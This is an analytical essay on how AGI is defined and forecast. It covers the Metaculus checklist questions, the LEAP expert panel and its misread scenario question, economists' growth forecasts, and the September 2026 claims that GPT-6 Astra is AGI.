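*Suppose machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than people. How many more years will pass before it is feasible to automate every occupation? If your answer is more than zero, name an occupation that would still be out of reach, and say what part of it machines could not do.*

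A respondent who names the priesthood because congregations would object has been thinking about adoption. They should make the FAOL date earlier and give their original date in answer to a separate question about adoption. Someone who says "I forgot about surgery" has been thinking of easy tasks and should make the HLMI date later. In both cases the sharper question has improved the forecast, provided that respondents stick to their revised answers when asked again a few weeks later.

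It would be a bad sign if the order of the questions changed the answers. If people who saw the HLMI question first settle on dates around 2050 for both events, while people who saw the FAOL question first settle on dates around 2110, then the respondents took their estimates from the first question and had none of their own. AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, so it could check for this effect on a small scale. A standing panel would make the repeat interview easier. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called LEAP, whose spring 2026 forecasts appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

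Accuracy on short-range forecasts can't replace such a test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

The equivalent test for extinction is to ask each respondent for the total risk and then for the part that comes from loss of control. Anyone whose part exceeds the total will notice the mistake, and which number they change would show which one they had thought about. Estimates that break the risk of catastrophe into separate steps make this kind of check routine.

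## General intelligence as a checklist: the Metaculus questions

AI Impacts left its respondents to interpret "every task" for themselves. In 2020 Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, instead drew up two short lists of tests, one for "weakly general" AI and one for "general" AI. For each list, it asked when a single system would pass every test. About 1,800 people have answered the first question and 1,900 the second, and writers on AI often quote the medians as dates for AGI.

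### The two lists

The weak question opened in January 2020 under the title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). It requires a system that can do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the test-taker works out what a pronoun refers to;
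- reach the 75th percentile of human test-takers on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The strong question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, followed in August 2020. Its four tests are harder, and the list promises only that "at least some humans" could pass them all:

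- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask questions designed to unmask the machine;
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions a person could read;
- average at least 90% on a set of exam questions from dozens of subjects, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and known as MMLU;
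- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

Both questions also require one unified system. On the strong list, this means the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or name the parts of the car as it builds it. This requirement is meant to rule out a bundle of four specialised programs.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies the strong question onto a play-money betting site. It is settled by whichever of three things happens first: a demonstration of a system that passes every test, a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers that it would pass, or a vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. A company could therefore settle the question without its system attempting the model car task,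 if people believed the company's statement.

### How the medians moved

Metaculus reports the date by which forecasters see a 50% chance, along with the range from the 25% date to the 75% date. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median for the weak question was 2050 in early 2020, then fell to October 2042, and about a year after that fell to January 2026. The median had reached 18 October 2025 by the time the Manifold betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, and it then began moving later. The table gives later snapshots, including one of the strong question from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

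| When | Weak question | Strong question | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 11 Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 to Oct 2029) | | Metaculus |
| By February 2025 | | 4 Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 to Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025 to May 2030) | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | | Sep 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| By June 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | | Metaculus |
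| July 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 to Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) | Metaculus |
| December 2026 | | 15 Apr 2030 | Metaculus |

From late 2024 to mid-2026, the weak median stayed roughly two years away. Forecasters then brought it forward by ten months. They pushed the strong median back by three years during 2025, but in December 2026, after almost two years of rapid progress in AI, it is eleven days from where it stood in early 2025.

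### What is left on the lists

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, considers three of the four weak criteria met, according to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*. He generously credits GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT, which leaves only the Atari game.

GPT-4 scored well above the mathematics threshold in 2023, and later models are far better. The condition on training data is harder to meet, because developers train their models on much of the public web, which contains many SAT exams, and none of them has a commercial reason to filter the exams out. On the Winograd test, GPT-3 fell slightly short of 90% on the original problems and well short on the harder WinoGrande set. Current models would very probably pass, but few developers still publish a score.

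The organisers of the Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest, held it for the last time in 2019, without judges, and then ended it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the format of the earlier finals. Each of four judges questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes in each of four rounds, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. When Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) came due in March 2025, the site resolved it as "Ambiguous". The weak question avoids this problem because it requires only a test of the same type, but someone has to decide which experiment is similar enough.

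GPT-4.5 has the best-known claim to meeting this criterion. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* cites an experiment in which people took it for the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like one. Those chats were short, though. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* calls this criterion the hardest of the four because an expert judge can keep probing any weakness. Ordinary chatbots give themselves away by refusing certain requests or knowing too much, so to win, somebody would have to train a model to appear less capable than it is. The creator of the program that won bronze in 2018 remarked that quoting Norway's exact population would not seem very human.

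That leaves *Montezuma's Revenge*, where programs have made progress, but not the kind required. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, a program that learns each game from scratch by trial and error. Its median run averaged 5,108 points late in training, against 4,753 for a human reference player. But training took 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play, and the weak question allows only 100 hours. A player can also finish the first level after visiting 15 of the 24 rooms, so training a program to score points does little to make it explore the others. Wayfarer also can't talk, so it would fail the one-system clause even if it learned faster. Nobody has yet shown a general model exploring every room within the time limit, though it isn't clear how many people have tried.

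On the strong list, leading models passed the exam threshold some time ago, and developers have largely moved from APPS to harder coding tests. The long Turing test remains open. In October 2025, the Metaculus page for *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (Barnett, 2020) showed an 85% chance that an AI would pass the test in that bet. A related question about when an AI would pass a "long, informed, adversarial" test had a median of May 2029.

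The model car will probably take the longest of the items. It requires a general model to control a robot. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Claude plays robotics* by giving language models control of several robot bodies, including a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 could not get a four-legged robot through a set of tasks on its own. By May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of the tasks in under ten minutes. It failed to reposition a ball, however, and fitting together the small parts of a model Ferrari takes much finer handling.

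### The slowest item sets the date

A system passes a checklist on the day it passes the last item. For any date t, the probability of passing the whole list therefore cannot exceed the probability of passing its least likely item:

P(all items by t) ≤ the smallest P(item i by t)

Suppose a forecaster regards the exam and coding tests as done, gives the other two tests the probabilities below, and treats them as independent. The numbers are invented.

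| By the end of | Turing test | Model car | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 2029 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 2031 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Drawing straight lines between these points puts the 50% date in May 2030 for the car and October 2030 for the whole list. If a model passed the Turing test tomorrow, the date for the whole list would move only five months earlier, to the date for the car. An AI finding a cure for a major disease need not move it at all, but a robot assembling a bicycle from a manual should move it years earlier.

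Assuming independence is pessimistic here. If the same breakthroughs would help with both tests, the probability of passing the whole list is closer to that of passing the car test alone. Either way, someone who follows the written criteria is mostly forecasting robotics. The actual medians from October 2025 are at least consistent with this. The median was 2033 for the strong question and 2029 for the long Turing test, so something else on the list accounted for the four-year difference.

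### Too strict and too lax

Critics of the strong question object first to the requirement that the system be able to assemble a model car. Software that could do any job a person does from a laptop would transform the economy and speed up research, including research on AI, yet the question would stay open until a robot could also assemble the model.

Their other complaint is that the list is too easy. No test on it takes more than a couple of hours, except perhaps the car test, and none requires a discovery. A system could pass all four without being able to run a project for a month or come up with a new scientific idea. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small betting market on whether its creator will find it absurd to call the system that passes the tests AGI. The market stood at 76%. The creator's rough standard is whether basic limitations would keep the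 system from tasks such as running a company or developing new medicines.

Both complaints can be true, because a system could pass the list without being able to do every remote job, or do every remote job without passing the list. The date forecast for passing the list is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on when a machine that can do every remote job will arrive. It would be an upper bound if the list were only too strict, and a lower bound if it were only too lax.

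### Answering the title

All of this assumes that forecasters read the criteria. They may instead be answering the title, using their own definition of "general AI". Metaculus once used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" for the strong question, and the phrase is still in the web address. The current title is more modest, but related questions on the site still use the term "AGI".

Some of the evidence is on the strong question's page, where users list the factors they think matter most. In December 2026 these included a collapse in funding, American regulation, a war over Taiwan, electricity supply and the solution of the alignment problem. None of the factors concerned robots, Turing tests or exams. Several were labelled in ways that seem reversed. For example, the funding collapse was marked as hastening general AI. The list is only weak evidence because these factors would affect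 almost any forecast about AI.

The medians don't fit together well either. In July 2026, Metaculus users expected superintelligent AI 28 months after an AI passes the weak list. Adding that to the weak median gives January 2030, ten months before the strong median at the time. This is odd because a superintelligence should be able to build the toy car on the strong list as soon as it arrives. Medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about the delay, but people who had the car in mind would have had reason to notice the problem.

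A third clue comes from questions about the world "five years after AGI". The median forecast for the share of the US population in work is 39.7%, compared with close to 60% today. An AI that could pass two exams, chat for two hours and assemble a model Ferrari would not put a third of American workers out of their jobs through those abilities alone. The 28 people who answered may expect AI to be far more capable in other ways by the time it can do those things, or they may have ignored the list and pictured AGI in the everyday sense.

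If some forecasters answer based on the resolution criteria and others based on the question's title, the community median mixes two readings in unknown proportions. Metaculus could find the proportions by asking forecasters for two dates, one for meeting the criteria and one for AGI as they understand the term.

### What fixed criteria are good for

The alternative to a checklist is often no definition at all. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that the report never defines the term, so nobody knows how to grade the prediction. The omission is unfortunate because Benaich grades his own predictions. Of the previous year's ten, he judged two right, five partly right and three wrong.

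Written criteria also stop people from changing the standard to suit their conclusions. Sceptics can't dismiss a system that meets the criteria by saying that real intelligence is something else, and enthusiasts can't claim that AGI has arrived before a system meets them, as some already have. A shared definition also helps to isolate real disagreement. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave the strong definition a 25% chance of being met by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with excellent track records, gave it about 28% by 2030. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts explains part of the change. Assuming both groups read the definition, its wording explains none of it.

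The criteria have changed, however. The older wording on Manifold requires both the 90% average and at least 75% in every exam subject. The March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki requires only the average. The change is sensible, since some subjects in the dataset have many faulty answers, but it made the test easier while the forecast was running.

Because the weak question has fixed criteria, its forecasts can already be partly graded. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated AI progress. Forecasters on the weak question erred in the other direction. They once gave a 25% chance that the list would be completed by July 2024, and later a 50% chance by January 2026. The question was still open in July 2026. A couple of missed dates prove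 little about the forecasters' skill. But the list has taken longer than expected even though AI did better than expected, which suggests that the list no longer tracks the progress it was meant to measure.

By Carnap's criteria for a good explication, the checklists do best on exactness, though "reliably", "equivalent" and the committee vote leave room for argument. They have lost much of their similarity to the concept they replaced. In 2020 it was reasonable to expect that a machine that passed these tests could also do most of what an educated person can, because the abilities go together in people. AI acquired them in a different order, and the remaining tests involve a video game, a contest that no longer exists and a toy car. The checklists have become less fruitful for the same reason. Someone choosing a career or drafting a law learns little from the date on which one system will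 have done all of these things.

Metaculus could easily fix much of the problem by asking for a date for each item as well as for the whole list. Readers who don't care about the model car could then leave it out.

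## Letting a panel decide: the LEAP forecasts

Instead of using a fixed checklist, forecasters can leave the decision to a future panel of judges and predict what the judges will say. They call this intersubjective resolution. The judges can consider developments nobody foresaw, but the forecast then depends on both what AI will be able to do and how the judges will use the word.

### One philosopher as judge

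In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. One question was when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. The median probabilities appear in a post by Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*:

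| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Participants stopped updating these forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. A survey after the tournament makes them more useful because it asked about AGI without mentioning Bostrom. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transform the world as profoundly as such systems would. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, although superforecasters who took both surveys had given Bostrom's verdict a 21% chance by 2050. Experts also gave AGI by 2070 a lower chance than Bostrom's verdict by 2050.

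The forecasters may have expected Bostrom to apply a lower standard than the survey's definition, or to announce AGI too early. They may also have answered the later survey less carefully, since it offered no reward for accuracy. Nobody asked them what they thought Bostrom meant by AGI, so we can't tell how much each factor mattered.

Relying on a single judge is also a practical risk. Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 needs a rule for replacing him. A panel can continue as its members are replaced, and one member's eccentric use of a word has little effect on its vote.

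### The panel and its three scenarios

The institute launched such a panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three monthly surveys. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of them: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy.

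The experts who replied were not representative of those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results hardly changed.

Most LEAP questions have an outcome that anyone can look up, such as the best score on a mathematics benchmark. For a few, the outcome is what the panel itself will say later. One of these, in the first survey, was about how panelists will describe AI progress at the end of 2030. They will choose whichever of three scenarios fits best. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, later used the same scenarios and summarize them roughly as follows:

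- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can.
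- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, writes prize-worthy books, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, regardless of how many people use it. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person can.

In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely mirror the slow one. The survey question did not ask experts for these probabilities.

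### Three questions that sound alike

Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake, and titotal, who writes there under a pseudonym, worked out its consequences. The published number could have been an answer to any of these questions:

1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is the panel to pick "rapid", meaning that more panelists choose it than choose either alternative?
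3. What share of panelists will pick "rapid"?

The survey asked for the share of panelists. A footnote in the report said the question was about the panel's most common choice, and the main text presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress itself.

The three answers can differ a great deal. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, she still expects 20% to pick "rapid", because some people are easily impressed. The share she should expect on average is

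0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.361

or about 36%. This is her best answer if the institute penalizes the square of her error, which titotal reports is the rule. If the penalty were the plain size of the error, her best answer would be 20%. That would be exactly right 77% of the time and 70 points too low otherwise, an average error of 16 points, whereas answering 36% would give an average error of 25 points. Her answer to the question about the panel's most common choice is 23%, because on her assumptions "rapid" wins the vote only when progress really is rapid. (In titotal's version this answer is also 36%, because there the 90% and 20% are the chances that the panel as a whole reaches that verdict.)

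Anyone reading the report has to work backwards. If s is the share a panelist predicted, a the share she expects to pick "rapid" when it has happened, and b the share she expects when it has not, then the probability she gives rapid progress is

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

This is the same arithmetic that recovered Ana's weights from her headline number. For an answer of 23%, it gives very different results depending on how the panelist expects others to vote:

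| Expected share if progress is rapid | Expected share if it is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Most panelists probably did not do this. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it scenario descriptions, and it did not end with a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, later admitted that he had misread it. If most panelists made the same mistake and simply gave their probability of rapid progress, the original report was accurate by accident, but nobody can tell from the answers whether they did.

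Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Anyone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to choose "slow", because it is the closest match. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how likely that description is to come true.

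### The correction and the defence

The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Two of the institute's researchers, Ezra Karger and Connacher Murphy, also defended the question's design to titotal.

They mainly argued that the question can be scored, because anyone can count the votes in 2030 even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. Karger also imagined a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say that progress is rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say separates his view from the group's, and the institute can reward him if he predicts their answers correctly.

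The first argument is sound, and it is the reason for using a panel. The second is weaker, because readers also can't learn what Bob thinks about AI from his prediction. As titotal points out, one person might predict an even vote because he thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and expects the panel to recognize it. Another might predict the same because he expects the panelists to choose at random.

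Karger also replied that the mistake concerned one question and did not much affect the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts this, but notes that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that the result from the question with the mistake was the one people were most likely to quote.

titotal suggests asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would agree with them if a given scenario came true. This would answer the question readers care about while leaving something to score. It would also expose inconsistencies, since a panelist's probabilities and expected shares together imply a prediction for the vote.

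Karger and colleagues also describe LEAP as a three-year survey, so it is due to end in 2028, more than two years before the vote. The institute will have to extend the panel or call its members back. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second. If the people who remain in 2030 are unusually enthusiastic about AI, more of the panel will choose "rapid" regardless of how fast AI has actually progressed.

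### When a majority will say that AGI exists

In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
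- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This avoids the main complaint about the Metaculus checklists because it doesn't require a robot to build a model car. Fixing the comparison at 2025 also prevents the standard from rising as professionals learn to work with AI.

Experts and superforecasters on the panel both gave a median probability of 80% that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

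The institute summarized this as a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050, which omits the assumption. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). That person's overall probability would reach 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is in the late 2050s if one interpolates linearly between the published dates.

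It also omits the vote. The forecast is for the year in which a majority will agree that AGI exists, and the system could arrive earlier. If panelists take three years to become convinced that the conditions hold, agreement in 2050 means the system arrived in 2047. The majority could also agree too early, before a system meets the conditions. Nobody is likely to test a system in every office occupation, so many panelists will have to vote on a general impression. By then, "AGI" may also have an everyday meaning that is easier to satisfy.

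The institute's post contains two definitions. A footnote describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that beats 95% of lawyers could meet the standard in the main text but not the one in the footnote. The footnote is looser in other ways, since it has no cost limit and does not mention every occupation, but someone who remembered only the footnote would be forecasting a more skilled system.

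A majority vote is still easier to forecast than a vote share. It either happens or it doesn't, so panelists can give a probability, which avoids the confusion over how to answer the 2030 question. LEAP doesn't have to use a vote where a published measurement exists, as with its forecasts of how long a task AI can complete.

Asking a standing panel the same question again can also show whether people have changed their minds. In its first and eighth surveys, LEAP asked how AI's impact by 2040 will rank on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. A change in definition or respondents can't explain these increases.

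### What economists disagree about once the scenario is fixed

Letting a panel decide postpones the problem of definition. The scenarios can address it now by having everyone assume the same described future and forecast what follows. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement about AI and the economy is about "the AI, not the economics." If it does come mainly from different expectations about AI, it should shrink when everyone assumes the same future.

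Karger and colleagues tested this between October 2025 and February 2026, with a sample that included 69 economists. As in LEAP, respondents estimated how likely a panel of experts would be to judge each scenario the best match. The economists' average probabilities for 2030 were 38.6% for the slow scenario, 47.4% for the moderate one and 14.0% for the rapid one. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study for general readers, describes the last figure as a 14% chance of the rapid scenario "materializing", which is much the same slip as in the first LEAP report.

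The economists then forecast average annual growth in American GDP over the five years to 2030. Their median forecast was 2.5% overall, 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. They expected that by 2050 the rapid scenario would bring growth of 3.5% and reduce the share of adults working or looking for work from about 62% now to 55%. These are large changes, but the United States has seen similar figures before.

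The economists' growth forecasts varied more when they all assumed the rapid scenario than when no scenario was specified. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5% in the rapid scenario, and from 2.0% to 3.0% with no scenario specified.

Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts into parts to find out where the disagreement came from. Two economists can disagree about growth because one gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance and the other 50%, even if both expect 8% growth with it and 2% without it. Their overall forecasts would be 2.6% and 5.0%. They can also agree on the chance of rapid progress but disagree about how much growth it would bring. Each economist is also uncertain about which scenario will happen and how much growth there would be within it.

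Let Y be growth, let R record whether progress is rapid, and let I be an economist drawn at random. Writing E for an average and V for a variance, the total is

V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y | R] | I])

For growth to 2030, the four terms, in order, have these shares:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
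| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the variance is uncertainty, which is not evidence of disagreement. Disagreement about growth within a scenario is over fifty times larger than the other kind of disagreement. The pattern is similar for the share of adults in the workforce in 2050, with corresponding figures of 39.7% and 0.2%. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham's view, that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

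The result is convincing for these economists, but a figure as low as 0.3% is unsurprising. The term behind it equals the variance in the economists' probabilities of rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the gap in average growth between the rapid scenario and the others. The published figures imply a gap of only about one percentage point, and half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%, so the term could hardly have been large. Among people who expect AI to multiply economic growth, the same differences in probability would matter far more. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations about AI.

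The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because the economists gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about the economy. The economists disagreed widely about this, with the middle half giving the slow scenario a probability between 16.8% and 60%. But expected growth differs by only 0.6 points between the two scenarios, and a rough calculation from these figures suggests that the merger accounts for about 2% of the total variance. Counting that 2% as disagreement about progress instead would not change the conclusion.

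A harder objection is that the economists may not have imagined the same future. The rapid scenario combines research, programming, writing and robotics, and it has no upper limit. One economist might picture AI that barely meets the description, while another pictures AI that far exceeds it. The calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues looked for this problem in the economists' written explanations and found that those who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This makes it less likely that the economists imagined very different futures, though they may not have written down everything they assumed.

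For other outcomes, the choice of scenario matters much more. In LEAP's ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Calculating an overall risk from those numbers requires a probability of rapid progress, and the first survey's answer could equally imply 23% or 4%. If we apply the slow figure to everything other than rapid progress for simplicity, the overall risk is 3.8% using the 23% and 2.3% using the 4%.

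## One system, many definitions: the claims that AGI arrived in September 2026

LEAP's experts expect that if a majority of their panel ever agrees that AGI exists, this will happen around 2050. In September 2026, two of the industry's best-known executives said AGI was already here.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that AGI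 had arrived.

Neither man named a test. Huang had offered a definition on Lex Fridman's podcast in the spring. According to R&D World, he counted an AI agent as AGI if it could create an app that briefly went viral and was worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's September post didn't include this definition. Brockman had called AGI "this almost blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A poll could check this claim about how people use the word, but he didn't cite one.

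Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

### Astra's results

On 10 September the AGI Society, a research society with its own journal and conference, compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) opens by saying that no such test is generally accepted.

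Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Other tests had no result for Astra. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot account for. Several more proposals on its list need a body or a lot of time, so nobody can settle them in launch week. Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires it to do the jobs that people get paid for.

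It was also unclear which system the claims were about. Within days, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. The AGI Society notes that the proof is still open to independent scrutiny. The Society treats the episode as evidence of what OpenAI can build, but warns that when abilities are spread across several systems, no single system necessarily has them all. The Metaculus checklists have a one-system clause for the same reason.

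### Four definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". It doesn't say whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts, and each choice changes the threshold. The evidence that Astra meets any version is thin. TechRepublic notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra had improved on long projects in knowledge work, but that its score had fallen by about as much on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd uses a similar standard, that you would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job, and judges that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6,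 clearly missed it.

OpenAI also defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) sets this second definition beside Brockman's remark. A model that beats nearly everyone at mathematics is much easier to call AGI under this definition than under the first. So whether OpenAI's model counts as AGI may depend on which of the company's own definitions is used.

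*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, separates the breadth of tasks a system can do from how well it does them, a distinction the charter does not make. A general system is "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and "Competent" if it is at least as good as the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. Higher levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the top level requires outperforming everyone. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that the paper rated the language models of its day as Emerging and that "Competent AGI" is closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

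Defining AGI by breadth alone gives a very early date for its arrival. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. On those grounds, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Astra is at least at the Emerging level and plausibly at the Competent level. Most of its published scores don't establish which, because they give the percentage of tasks solved rather than where it would rank among skilled adults.

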